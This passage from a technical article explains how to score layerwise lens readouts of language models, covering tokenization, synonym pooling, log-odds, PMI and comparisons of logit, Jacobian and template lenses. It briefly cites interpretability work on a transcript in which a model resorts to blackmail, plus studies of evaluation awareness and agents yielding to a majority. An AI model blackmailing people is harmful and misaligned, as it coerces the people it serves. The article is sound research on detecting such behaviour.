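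The choice of which names to accept can change the score considerably. In an invented example where the correct answer is the United States, a middle layer gives "Washington" a probability of 0.12, "America" 0.10, the pronoun "us" 0.08, "USA" 0.04 and "US" 0.03. If the scorer ignores capitals and accepts all five, the score is 0.37. Without "Washington" and the pronoun it is 0.17, and without the ambiguous "America" as well it is 0.07.

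## Turning words into vocabulary tokens

A readout has one value per vocabulary token, not per word. Several tokens can stand for "flower", and a single token can begin hundreds of words. Scoring therefore requires converting the finished answer set into a list of tokens, and this conversion can change the score as much as a missing synonym does.

### Spaces, capitals and accents

Most vocabularies store a word together with the space before it. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) shows that in GPT-2, token 318 is " is" and token 262 is " the". The forms " flower" and "flower" are separate entries with unrelated numbers. Sometimes only one form exists. Wu and colleagues note that Llama-3 has a token for " llama" but none for "llama".

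Which version is more probable depends on the preceding text. Wu and colleagues found that it is usually the spaced version, but that the unspaced version is more probable after the plus sign in "a=b+c". They use whichever scores higher. The "fleur" prompt ends at an opening quotation mark, so the natural next token has no space, but a middle layer may show the spaced version, so it is safest to include both. It is also safest to include both capitalized and lowercase versions, except where a capital changes the word, as with "US".

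Accents should stay, because removing them can produce a different word. The French "préparation" becomes the English "preparation", and the German "schön" (beautiful) becomes "schon" (already). A computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent mark. The two forms look identical on screen, but a tokenizer splits them differently, so it helps to convert the whole list to the one-character form, which most web text uses.

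For each accepted form, the conversion then takes four steps:

1. Tokenize the prompt alone.
2. Tokenize the prompt with the form attached, exactly as the model would write it.
3. Check that the second sequence starts with the whole of the first. If it doesn't, the tokenizer has merged the end of the prompt with the start of the word, and the prompt needs a different ending.
4. Record the numbers of the tokens that are left over. The readout at the end of the prompt can show only the first of them.

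Llama-2's tokenizer adds a space before a word that stands alone, so the common shortcut of tokenizing the word by itself gives the token ID for " flower" when the prompt should be followed by "flower". Comparing token IDs is also better than comparing printed text, because some tokens contain only part of a character and many of these print as the same placeholder symbol.

### Every token that could begin the word

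Wendler and colleagues needed a rule that would also work for words without a token of their own. They defined the probability of a word $w$ at layer $\ell$ as a sum over all its starting tokens, the tokens that could be the first piece of the word:

$$P_\ell(w) = \sum_{t\,\in\,\mathrm{Start}(w)} p_\ell(t).$$

$\mathrm{Start}(w)$ contains every token in Llama-2's vocabulary that is a prefix of the word $w$, with or without a leading space. For "flower", these are "f", "fl", "flow" and so on up to the whole word, plus the same prefixes with a leading space. For Chinese and Russian, the set also includes tokens for single bytes.

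The rule makes it possible to score words that are split into several tokens. If a vocabulary splits the German "Blume" into "Bl" and "ume", a scorer that accepts only whole words would give German a zero at every layer, even when the model is about to write "Blume".

However, short prefixes belong to many words. "F" begins "fish" and "father", and "fl" begins "flag" and "floor". Both also begin "fleur", the French word in the prompt, so a model about to copy "fleur" would get credit for the English "flower".

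There is also a theoretical objection to counting a partial token such as "fl" as evidence for "flower". *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) points out that a tokenizer normally encodes each word in only one way. If it splits "probability" into " prob" and "ability", it will never produce " p", "r", "o", "b" and so on. A model that had learned this perfectly would give the unused splits no probability. So if "flower" has its own token, "fl" in the final layer is mostly evidence that some other word is coming. Real models do give unused splits a little probability, because softmax never outputs exactly zero. The objection is weaker for middle layers, because training acts on the model's final prediction and not on what a lens reads from those layers.

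Whole-word tokens can mislead too, because a longer word may begin with them. In Pimentel and Meister's example, the probability of " mark" after "She saw the" includes the probability of "marker". Their correction multiplies the usual value by a ratio:

$$p(w) = p(\text{tokens of } w)\times\frac{\Pr(\text{the next token starts a new word, after } w)}{\Pr(\text{the next token starts a new word, before } w)}.$$

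Suppose " mark" has a probability of 0.10 after "the", and a new word follows " mark" 70% of the time. If the model's probability of starting a new word after "the" was close to 1, the corrected probability is about 0.07. When Pimentel and Meister applied the correction to two earlier analyses, the measurements changed by statistically significant amounts but the conclusions stayed the same.

In a readout, the token "flower" can also be the start of "flowers", which is probably on the list, or "flowerpot", which is not. Checking this requires running the model again with "flower" added to the prompt and seeing whether a closing quotation mark comes next. This is worth doing mainly for tokens such as "black", which begins many common words.

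*From Language Models over Tokens* (2024) offers a more thorough solution. Its algorithms turn a model's token probabilities into probabilities for character strings, so it no longer matters how the tokenizer splits a word. On Llama 3.1 8B, the approximate version came within 0.00021 bits per character of the exact answer, at 46.3 characters per second. But the method is for a model's final predictions, and repeating it at every layer for every accepted word would be slow.

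### Characters split into bytes

The worst collisions come from byte tokens. UTF-8, the standard way to store text, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic letter and three for most Chinese characters. Llama-2 has a token for each possible byte, so it can write characters that have no token of their own.

"花" (flower) consists of the bytes 0xE8, 0x8A and 0xB1, so Wendler and colleagues added the probability of the token 0xE8 to that of the token "花". The first byte of a three-byte character fixes only 4 of the 16 bits that identify it. The other 12 bits can vary, so $2^{12}$ = 4,096 code points (the numbers Unicode assigns to characters) start with 0xE8, including those for "草" (grass) and "茶" (tea).

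0xE5 is also the first byte of 4,096 code points, including "大" (big) and "小" (small). In the earlier prompt that asks for the opposite of "小", a scorer that counts 0xE5 would give the right answer and the word in the prompt the same credit. All 20,992 characters in Unicode's main Chinese block start with one of six bytes, and Japanese uses many of those characters too.

The first two bytes still leave 64 possible code points, so they don't identify the character. For example, "大", "天" (sky) and "夜" (night) share their first two bytes. This matters for models whose vocabularies contain two-byte fragments. In Russian, one first byte covers all lower-case letters from "а" to "п" and another covers the rest, so the first byte shows only which half of the alphabet a lower-case word starts in.

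Counting the byte has little benefit for "花", because the character has its own token in Llama-2 and the tokenizer would not normally split it into bytes. Counting it probably did little harm in this study either, as long as the byte tokens had little probability. But a scorer should count a byte only when the tokenizer uses it for the word, and then only together with the bytes that follow.

### Stricter rules and the words they remove

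The table compares four rules on an invented readout. The vocabulary has a token for "flower" but splits "Blume" into "Bl" and "ume". One middle layer gives "f" a probability of 0.04, "fl" 0.06, "flow" 0.02, "flower" 0.30, "B" 0.02 and "Bl" 0.05. Each value is the sum of the probabilities for the versions with and without a leading space.

| Rule | "flower" | "Blume" |
|---|---|---|
| Every starting token | 0.42 | 0.07 |
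| Only prefixes of four or more letters | 0.32 | 0 |
| Only the tokenizer's own first token | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Only words that are a single token | 0.30 | Word dropped |

A minimum length excludes "f" and "fl", but it also gives "Blume" a score of zero, which could be mistaken for a finding about the model. No single length suits every script, since one Chinese character can be a whole word. Length is also an unreliable measure of how well a fragment identifies a word, because "photo" has five letters but begins many words. Counting the common words that start with a fragment is a better test.

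Scoring only the first token that the tokenizer actually produces avoids the unused splits, but it treats the two languages unequally. The English score counts only the complete word, while the German score counts "Bl", which also begins "Blut" (blood) and "Blatt" (leaf). Some of the German score may belong to those other words.

Single-token words are the easiest to interpret, but restricting a test to them changes which words it includes. For example, only 15 (13%) of Wendler and colleagues' Russian words would remain, which is too few to support strong conclusions.

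Schut and colleagues give similar counts for two newer models, from which one can work out the share of their test words that are single tokens:

| Language | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 73% | 88% |
| Mandarin | 55% | 78% |
| French | 31% | 61% |
| Dutch | 30% | 53% |
| German | 27% | 52% |

The words were deliberately chosen to vary in token length, so these figures aren't estimates for the languages as a whole, but the comparison between the models is still useful. A single-token rule would keep about twice as many German words for Gemma as for Llama, so a difference between the models could come from their being tested on different words. Testing both models only on words that are single tokens in both vocabularies avoids this.

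The rule also favours certain kinds of words. Wu and colleagues compared Chinese and English at positions in running text where the next token was a complete Chinese word with a single-token English translation. In their example, "今天" (today) and "是" (to be) are both complete words, but the filter keeps "今天" and discards "是", one of the most common words in Chinese, because its translation takes more than one token.

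*Copy First, Translate Later* argues that earlier studies favoured frequent, simple nouns because they needed unique first tokens. Its own test has 125 concepts: 40 nouns, 40 verbs, 25 adjectives and 20 adverbs. It even keeps words that are identical in two languages, such as "ala", which means "wing" in both Spanish and Italian. A sample of mostly nouns will probably exaggerate the role of English.

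A reasonable default is to count the first token the tokenizer produces for each spelling and to report single-token words separately. If the answer appears at about the same layer in both cases, word fragments are probably not causing the result. The sum over all starting tokens is useful as an upper limit.

### No token in two competing sets

When a study compares two answers, a shared token is worse than an ambiguous one, because its probability counts toward both answers. Dumas and colleagues therefore require that no token belong to more than one of the sets they compare. In their main experiment, they copied internal vectors from a prompt about one concept into a prompt about another and tracked both concepts in several languages. With Italian, Chinese and English, this makes six sets, no two of which may share a token.

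Words in the same answer set can harmlessly share a first token. "Katze" and "Kater" are both German words for a cat, so "Kat" can begin either, and its probability counts once.

One of their illustrations uses the concepts "book" and "lemon", which are "libro" and "limone" in Italian. If every prefix counted toward a word's score, the two words would share "l" and, in most vocabularies, "li". Suppose a layer gives "l" a probability of 0.02, "li" 0.10, "lib" 0.25 and "lim" 0.03. "Libro" then scores 0.37 and "limone" 0.15. These scores sum to 0.52, although the four tokens' probabilities sum to only 0.40, because "l" and "li" are counted twice.

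The simplest fix is to delete "l" and "li" from both sets. "Libro" then scores 0.25 and "limone" 0.03, and the remaining 0.12 counts toward neither. "Libro" now scores about 8 times as high as "limone", up from about 2.5 times, so the shared tokens had hidden most of the difference.

Deleting shared tokens works only if each word keeps the token that the tokenizer uses for it. If the tokenizer splits "limone" into "li" and "mone", deleting "li" leaves the word with almost no way to score, whatever the model represents, so the pair must be dropped. Dumas and colleagues' procedure skips any pair with a collision. One could replace "lemon" with "dog", because "libro", "book", "cane" and "dog" all start with different letters.

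If single letters count as starting tokens, the condition requires the two words to have different first letters. This excludes most pairs of related words in European languages, including "limone" and "lemon". Using only the first token the tokenizer produces keeps many of these pairs.

The condition only prevents confusion among the answers being compared. "Kat" also begins "Katastrophe" and "Katalog", and an overlap check won't detect this unless one of those words has its own set.

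### Scoring a long word token by token

A first token can match the word a scorer is looking for even when the model goes on to write a different word. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, a model had to translate the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) into French. It copied the first token, "irr", and then continued with "irréparable" (irreparable). The correct answer was "erroné". A scorer that checked only "irr" would probably record a copy of the German word, but the later tokens show that the model had switched to a French word with another meaning.

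The study avoids this with teacher forcing, which means adding the tokens of a chosen word to the prompt one after another, whether or not the model would have picked them. At each step, the logit lens gives the log probability of the next correct token at every layer. For a word with tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the score is the average:

$$s_\ell(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\ell\big(w_i \mid \text{prompt}, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}\big).$$

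Teacher forcing differs from the step-by-step decoding in the translation-barrier study, where the model chose the tokens itself. It can score an answer that never reaches the top of the readout, and a single run scores one word at every layer. The researchers used it to compare each translation with the copied source word by subtracting one score from the other at every layer.

Dividing by $n$, known as length normalization, offsets the disadvantage of long words, whose totals can only fall with each extra token. But it can also give them an unfair advantage. Suppose "erroné" takes three tokens with probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.95, while its synonym "faux" is a single token with a probability of 0.30. The whole word "erroné" has a probability of only 0.043, a seventh of that of "faux", yet its normalized score is higher (−1.05 versus −1.20).

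The later tokens raise the average because they are easy to predict. Once most of "erroné" is in the prompt, almost any model that has learned French spelling can finish it. A high score on the last token therefore doesn't show that the layer represented the meaning before the first token. The easiest safeguard is to report the first token's log probability next to the normalized score, because if only the later tokens score well, the lens is mostly measuring spelling.

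### The template lens

Teacher forcing also changes the text the model reads, so it can't show whether a long word is present earlier, such as while the model is still reading a question. The Jacobian lens can be applied at any position, but it has one direction per token, so it shows only pieces of long words. In an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues build a lens with one direction per word.

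They start with about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, Claude writes short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it, on different topics and without using the word anywhere. The researchers run the model on these passages and average the vectors at the last position of each, which gives $\mu_w(\ell)$ for layer $\ell$. The varied topics largely cancel out, and what remains is mainly what the passages have in common, namely that $w$ comes next. The template for the word is

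$$t_w(\ell) = \big(\Sigma_\ell + \lambda I\big)^{-1}\big(\mu_w(\ell) - \mu(\ell)\big).$$

Here $\mu(\ell)$ is the mean over all the words, and subtracting it removes what is typical of being about to say any word. $\Sigma_\ell$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors, and multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable. A word's score is the product of its template and the vector under study, computed without the output matrix.

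The template is related to the Jacobian lens through a result called Stein's lemma. For a vector $x$ with a Gaussian distribution and a smooth function $g$, it states that

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)(x-\mu)\big].$$

If $g$ is the probability that the model continues with $w$, the left side is roughly what the Jacobian lens measures and the right side is roughly the template. Real internal vectors aren't Gaussian, and the next word depends on more than one of them, so the lemma is only a reason to expect the lens and the template to behave similarly.

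On a transcript in which a model resorts to blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed the fragments "black" and "ext", while the template lens showed "blackmail". On a question whose unstated middle step was photosynthesis, the Jacobian lens showed only "phot". Templates also work for interventions. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the "Tchaikovsky" template for the "Beethoven" template inside the model changed the answer to "German", but swapping the Jacobian lens's directions for "tch" and "beeth" did not.

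They then took 126 multi-step questions whose middle step was a word of one to four tokens and checked whether that word reached the top ten of the readout. The Jacobian lens did well on single-token words but got sharply worse as words grew longer, and averaging its scores over a word's tokens didn't help. The template lens did about equally well at every length. They saw the same pattern when they exchanged concepts in 112 pairs, 59 of which involved multi-token words.

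For single-token words, neither lens was clearly better. The template lens was slightly worse at readouts and somewhat better at exchanges on these questions, but the reverse was true on another set of 50. The top-ten comparison is also a little uneven, because one lens ranks 12,700 real words and the other ranks every token in the vocabulary, including fragments.

The template lens has several faults:

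- It sometimes shows the final answer in early layers and skips the steps before it, as the tuned lens does.
- Its final-layer readout is unreliable. When the model's next word was one of the 12,700, it appeared in the top ten only 67% of the time.
- A few irrelevant words keep appearing near the top on all sorts of text. The researchers filter them out, which they admit is not a principled solution.
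- It is expensive. Each word takes a few hundred runs of the model, so at 300 runs per word the full list would take 3.8 million.

The first fault is the most serious for anyone who wants to know at which layer an answer appears, because it can make the answer seem to appear earlier than it does. The work of making templates matters less for scoring, where a researcher needs them only for the answer set and a good selection of wrong answers. Synonyms still need separate templates, and translations would presumably need passages in their own languages.

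Gurnee and colleagues also tried a method without a word list, called the oracle lens. It uses one model trained to turn phrases into templates and another trained to propose phrases whose templates add up to the vector under study. In the blackmail transcript, it produced "blackmail him by revealing" at an unremarkable word near the end of an email. Someone still has to judge whether its free-text output contains the answer, so it is better suited to finding forms missing from the list than to scoring those already on it.

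## Combining many forms into one score

An answer's token set may have a dozen members, and a readout gives each one a probability at every layer. A researcher has to combine those probabilities into one number to judge whether a layer shows the answer. In the definitions below, $A$ is the answer's token set, $B$ is a wrong answer's token set, and $p_\ell(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at layer $\ell$.

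| Score | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Summed probability | $\sum_{v\in A} p_\ell(v)$ | How much of the readout goes to this meaning? |
| Highest single probability | $\max_{v\in A} p_\ell(v)$ | How strongly does the readout favour any one form? |
| Best rank | $\min_{v\in A} \mathrm{rank}_\ell(v)$ | How close does any form come to the top of the vocabulary? |
| Presence in the top $k$ | 1 if the best rank is $k$ or better, otherwise 0 | Would someone who reads the top $k$ tokens see the answer? |
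| Log-odds | $\log\dfrac{\sum_{v\in A} p_\ell(v)}{\sum_{v\in B} p_\ell(v)}$ | Does the readout favour the right answer over a particular wrong one? |

*Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, scores each name by the best rank among the first tokens of its content words. Words like "University" don't count, since they don't distinguish the University of Mumbai from the University of Birmingham. The study also removes any token shared by two names with different roles in the same question.

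### The "shop" example

Suppose a prompt asks for the French translation of "shop". The answer set is "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique", and the rival is "maison" (house). The table shows invented probabilities for three layers. No token outside the table has a probability above 0.05 at any of these layers.

| | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "commerce" | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
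| "magasin" | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| "boutique" | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| "maison" (rival) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Sum for the answer | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Maximum for the answer | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Best rank for the answer | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Log-odds against the rival | −0.27 | 0.44 | 2.01 |

At layer 20, the rival scores higher by maximum (0.20 to 0.12), but the answer scores higher by sum (0.31 to 0.20). The layer at which the answer first appears therefore depends on the score: layer 16 if a place in the top five is enough, layer 20 if the sum has to exceed the rival, and layer 24 if a single form has to exceed it. A paper's claim that "the answer emerges at layer 20" is incomplete unless the paper names the score.

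The comparison at layer 20 is also biased against the rival, because it counts one form of the rival and three of the answer. If "domicile" and "logement" had 0.05 each and "demeure" had 0.03, "house" would total 0.33 and win by sum as well. Log-odds are informative only if both sets include synonyms.

Log-odds don't show the total probability of the two sets of forms. Probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001 give the same log-odds as 0.3 and 0.1, although the first pair is close to noise, so it is best to report the total probability next to the log-odds.

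Subtracting a second word list may help. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tested a list borrowed from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a median AUC of 0.531 across four benchmarks (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction). A difference score with an extended word list reached 0.717. Because the words also changed, the subtraction may account for only part of the improvement. On one benchmark, the difference score still did little better than chance (0.516).

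A less obvious weakness of sums is that they depend on how peaked the readout is. Doubling every logit squares each probability and then rescales them to total one. At layer 20, the three correct forms would then total $0.12^2+0.10^2+0.09^2=0.0325$ before rescaling, and "maison" would have $0.20^2=0.04$. The rival now scores higher by sum too, although the order of the tokens hasn't changed.

Some layers' readouts are much more peaked than others, as the entropy of Llama-2's readouts showed. Ranks don't change when all the logits grow by the same factor, so they are safer for comparing layers or lenses. But ranks don't capture the combined evidence from several forms, so three correct forms in second, third and fourth place score no better than one form in second place.

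### Surface form competition

"Maison" beats each correct word at layer 20 because the correct words split their probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in multiple-choice tests, where researchers usually take the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. In one question, a human wants to submerge himself in water, and the options for what he should use are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option, and leave so little for "whirlpool bath" that "puddle" scores higher.

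Their correction divides each option's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(y)=\log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x_{\text{domain}})}.$$

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. Here $x$ is the full prompt, such as "The bar closed because", and $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short string that indicates only the type of answer, here "because". A rare phrase is unlikely after either string, so its rarity largely cancels out, and the score measures how much more probable the phrase is after the full prompt than after the short string.

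In the "shop" example, suppose a neutral prompt gives "commerce" a probability of 0.04, "magasin" and "boutique" 0.01 each, and "maison" 0.10. At layer 20 of the real prompt, these probabilities are 3, 10, 9 and 2 times as high, respectively. Ranking words by this ratio puts each correct word above "maison" without a list of synonyms.

Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 16 test sets. At every model size, it scored best or tied for best on at least 62% of them. For the largest GPT-3, accuracy on the science questions of OpenBookQA rose from 33.2% to 58.0%, but on ARC Easy, another set of science questions, it fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that the correct answers in ARC Easy are often stock phrases, which are likely even without the question, so the division lowers their scores most.

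They also removed the competition directly by reversing questions about cause and effect. Normally, the model scores "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" as reasons why a bar closed, and gives them log probabilities of about −16 and −20. In the reversed version, each reason comes first and the model scores the same sentence about the bar closing. That sentence gets a log probability of about −12 in both cases, so the odd wording of the second reason no longer matters.

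### How much could unlisted words change?

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, gave the problem a formal definition. Let $L$ be the listed options and $G_y$ the set of all forms that mean the same as option $y$, including $y$ itself. The amount of surface form competition is the probability that goes to the unlisted forms:

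$$\mathrm{SFC}=\sum_{y\in L}\big[P(G_y\mid x)-P(y\mid x)\big]\;\le\;1-\sum_{y\in L}P(y\mid x).$$

It is usually impossible to compute the left side, because it requires every synonym of every option. The right side needs only the listed options. The inequality holds because the total probability of all the meanings can't exceed one.

The bound leads to a simple test. If the leading option has probability $P_1$ and the runner-up $P_2$, unlisted synonyms can't change the winner as long as

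$$1-\sum_{y\in L}P(y\mid x)<P_1-P_2.$$

For example, if "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remaining 0.10 can't raise the total for "puddle" above 0.45, even if all of it belongs to synonyms of "puddle".

Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that PMI doesn't calculate the pooled probability of a meaning and isn't guaranteed to select the same answer as that probability would. PMI also introduces another kind of competition. An option that answers many different questions has a high probability after the neutral prompt, so PMI lowers its score.

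They then asked whether models answer better when more of their probability falls on the listed options. They tested six models, mostly from the GPT-3 era, on three sets of multiple-choice questions, and varied the number of examples and whether the prompt showed the options. On MMLU's exam questions, showing the options without any question raised the options' total probability from 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised that total by only 3 more percentage points, but accuracy by 12.

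Higher probability on the answer options did not reliably go with higher accuracy. On MMLU, the rank correlation between the two was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 and 0.98 for text-davinci-003, which were both trained to follow instructions. It was −0.84 for GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, which were trained only to predict text. Those two models did best with the prompts that put the least probability on the options.

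The PMI correction also had mixed effects. It always helped when the prompt hid the options, but when the prompt showed the options, it generally lowered accuracy for the two strongest models. In *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, Cho et al. (2026) found that superficial features of the options affect both ordinary and length-normalized probabilities. Like the PMI correction, their alternative tries to isolate the effect of the question.

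### What carries over to the middle layers

Synonyms split probability in a layerwise readout just as they do in the output. The direct remedy is to add up their probabilities. This is easier for a readout of single words than for multiple-choice answers, which can be whole sentences with too many paraphrases to list.

The test for unlisted words also works with pooled sets in place of single options. At layer 24 of the "shop" example, the answer has 0.60 and the rival 0.08, which leaves 0.32 for everything else. The gap of 0.52 is larger than this remainder, so no missing synonym of "maison" could reverse the result. At layer 20, the gap is 0.11 and the remainder is 0.49, so missing words could reverse it. The test is strict because most of the remainder probably belongs to neither meaning. A result that fails it may still be right, but that result depends on the quality of the word lists.

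Showing the options in the prompt is a poor remedy for readouts, because a match could then come from copying the prompt. Worked examples with other words are safer. The four French-Chinese pairs in the "fleur" prompt, for instance, show what kind of answer to give without including "花".

PMI can be useful if the baseline comes from the same layer and the same lens. One can apply it to the whole token set:

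$$\mathrm{PMI}_\ell(A)=\log\frac{\sum_{v\in A}p_\ell(v\mid x)}{\sum_{v\in A}p_\ell(v\mid x_0)}.$$

For a translation prompt, $x_0$ could be the same examples followed by a different source word, averaged over many such words. The division removes any constant bias of the lens toward the tokens in $A$, and the logit lens does have such biases. A baseline from the final layer would not correct a bias that exists only in the middle layers.

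Division also exaggerates changes in tiny probabilities. A rise from 0.000001 to 0.0001 is a hundredfold increase, but the answer still has almost none of the readout's probability. PMI, like log-odds, should therefore be reported with the summed probability.

Probability and accuracy can diverge, so a claim that a layer has found the right word needs a rise in the log-odds as well as in the sum. Suppose the totals for "shop" words and "house" words both rise from 0.10 to 0.30 between two layers. The sum for the answer has tripled, but the log-odds between the two are still zero. The model may have identified only that it needs a French noun for a building, much as the models in the multiple-choice tests learned from the options what an answer looks like.

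### Pooling at each layer or following one synonym

*Copy First, Translate Later* picks the synonym that scores highest at the final layer and follows it through all the layers. This suits its teacher-forced scores, which are averages of log probabilities and can't be added across synonyms as probabilities can. Pooling synonyms of several tokens would require multiplying each synonym's token probabilities and then adding the products.

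In the "shop" example, "magasin" has the highest probability at layer 24. If that is the final layer, the method follows "magasin" all the way:

| Method | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the final winner ("magasin") | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Take the best form at each layer | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Add up all forms at each layer | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

At layer 16, "commerce" already had a share of 0.16, which shrank as the share of "magasin" grew. The readout switched from one correct word to another. The first row follows only "magasin", so the model appears to have almost nothing at layer 16 and to find the answer later.

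The second row has a different fault. It falls between layers 16 and 20 because the two words are nearly equal at layer 20 and neither is very high, so the answer wrongly appears to fade. Only the sum rises steadily. But the sum can't show a change of form either, so the most informative plot has one line for the total and a thinner line for each word.

Choosing by the final layer is riskiest for languages that the prompt didn't ask for. *Copy First, Translate Later* chooses a word this way for each of its nine languages, whichever one the prompt requests. If the prompt asks for German, the final layer gives English words very low scores, so a small difference may decide between "shop" and "store". The chosen word is then used to score English in the middle layers too, where the other word might have scored much higher.

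The same study's comparison of each translation with the copied source word is a form of log-odds. To find the layers that favour copying, the researchers looked at how this margin changes from one layer to the next:

$$m_\ell=\log p_\ell(w_{\text{target}})-\log p_\ell(w_{\text{source}}),\qquad \Delta m_\ell=m_{\ell+1}-m_\ell.$$

In the 24-layer model, the clearest shifts towards copying came between layers 7 and 8 and between layers 12 and 13. Measuring the change between two layers cancels out a bias towards one script if the bias is equally strong at both. But a switch from "commerce" to "magasin" would also raise the margin for "magasin", and would look like a shift from copying to translation. Repeating the analysis with pooled synonyms would show whether any of the shifts come from switches between synonyms.

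### Which lens recovers more hidden words?

Researchers also use these scores to compare lenses, and the choice of score can change which lens ranks highest. In an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses on the six types of prompt mentioned earlier: multi-step facts, associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and typos. Each prompt has a known intermediate answer, always a single-token word, that appears in neither the prompt nor the output.

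They applied each lens at one chosen position. A word counted as recovered at $k$ if it was among the top $k$ tokens at any layer, and pass@$k$ is the share of words recovered. They plotted pass@$k$ against $\log k$ and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens scores 1 if it always ranks the word first.

For a single word, this area is easy to work out. If $r$ is its best rank at any layer and $K$ is the largest cut-off, the word fails at every $k$ below $r$ and passes from there on, so its score is about

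$$1-\frac{\log r}{\log K}.$$

With $K=1{,}000$, a word scores 1 if it reaches rank 1, 0.67 if it reaches rank 10, and 0.33 if it reaches rank 100. Moving from rank 100 to rank 10 therefore raises the score as much as moving from rank 10 to rank 1.

The Jacobian lens came first on all six types. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and associations and large for the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing for associations and poetry. For those two types, the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, so predicting the next token well did not help recover the answer.

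*The Jacobian lens*, an educational web page, repeats the test for two of the lenses on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a far smaller model:

| Prompt type | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Multi-step facts | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Associations | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The Jacobian lens scores higher in every row, though the last two scores are so low that neither lens is much use there. The score keeps only the best rank and discards the layer where it occurred, so it can't show whether words become readable earlier or at more layers, which is how the page interprets a higher score.

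The page also has an example of how a score that follows a single form can miss the answer. The correct completion of its French prompt is the season after summer, "automne" (autumn). One of the tracked tokens, " autom", is the first piece of that word with a space in front, and it never came near the top ten. The prompt ends in an apostrophe, so the natural continuation has no space, and "automne" without a space was the fourth most likely token at the final layer. The English " autumn" had reached ninth place by layer 20. A score that took the best rank over all three tokens would have found the answer.

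*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, partially replicates the work on Qwen 3.6 27B with newly written prompts. The replication succeeded for multilingual prompts and typos but failed for poetry and arithmetic, possibly because of the model's abilities or errors in the experiment. Scores for associations were also low, but the reviewer counted those as a success because the prompts allowed only one correct answer and related words ranked much higher than others. The reviewer may be right, but made this judgement after seeing the readouts. Listing the acceptable words beforehand would have been a better test.

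The review summarized its results with the harmonic mean of the ranks, another choice that can affect a comparison. For ranks of 1, 10 and 1,000, the harmonic mean is 2.7 and the ordinary mean is 337. With the harmonic mean, a lens that succeeds completely on a few prompts scores well even if it fails on the rest.

An independent replication on GPT-2 seems to contradict all of this. It recorded how highly each lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, with a near tie at the remaining layer.

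However, this measures agreement with the output, not the recovery of hidden words. The Jacobian lens also came last on output agreement in Gurnee and colleagues' own comparison.

On GPT-2, the Jacobian lens also did worse than the logit lens at predicting tokens one to five places further on. This result is harder to dismiss, because the task should suit a lens that takes later positions into account, and fitting the lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made no real difference. But the predicted tokens came from the text itself, whereas the recovery test uses words that never appear in the text. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

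The replication exposed a weakness of rank scores as well. Keeping only the largest 1% of the Jacobian lens's weights made it win at 7 of the 11 layers in GPT-2 small. But it had only nine different top tokens across the 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Filler is often the correct next token, so a lens can get good ranks by putting it first every time. Reading the top tokens is the quickest way to catch this.

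*JLence*, a reproduction on four Qwen and Gemma models, shows how the better lens for a given model can depend on the score used. On a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the Jacobian lens for Qwen2.5-1.5B had "Paris" among its top five tokens between layers 7 and 13, while the logit lens did not until about layer 22. But in the middle layers, the logit lens's top token matched the model's own prediction at least as often as the Jacobian lens's did. Top-token agreement gives no credit for a word in third place, which a rank-based score would treat as nearly a success.

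In the 7-billion-parameter version, the Jacobian lens scored higher on both measures, with top-token agreement of 0.107 against 0.027 at layer 19. Model size may therefore explain part of GPT-2's result, along with the choice of score. Running the recovery test on GPT-2 would help separate the two effects, if someone can write multi-step prompts that such a small model answers correctly.

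## Ruling out chance, copying and wrong senses

Adding answers to a set never lowers its score, even on pure noise. A high score from a long list is therefore weak evidence until we know how a list of wrong answers scores on the same readouts.

### How often noise produces a match

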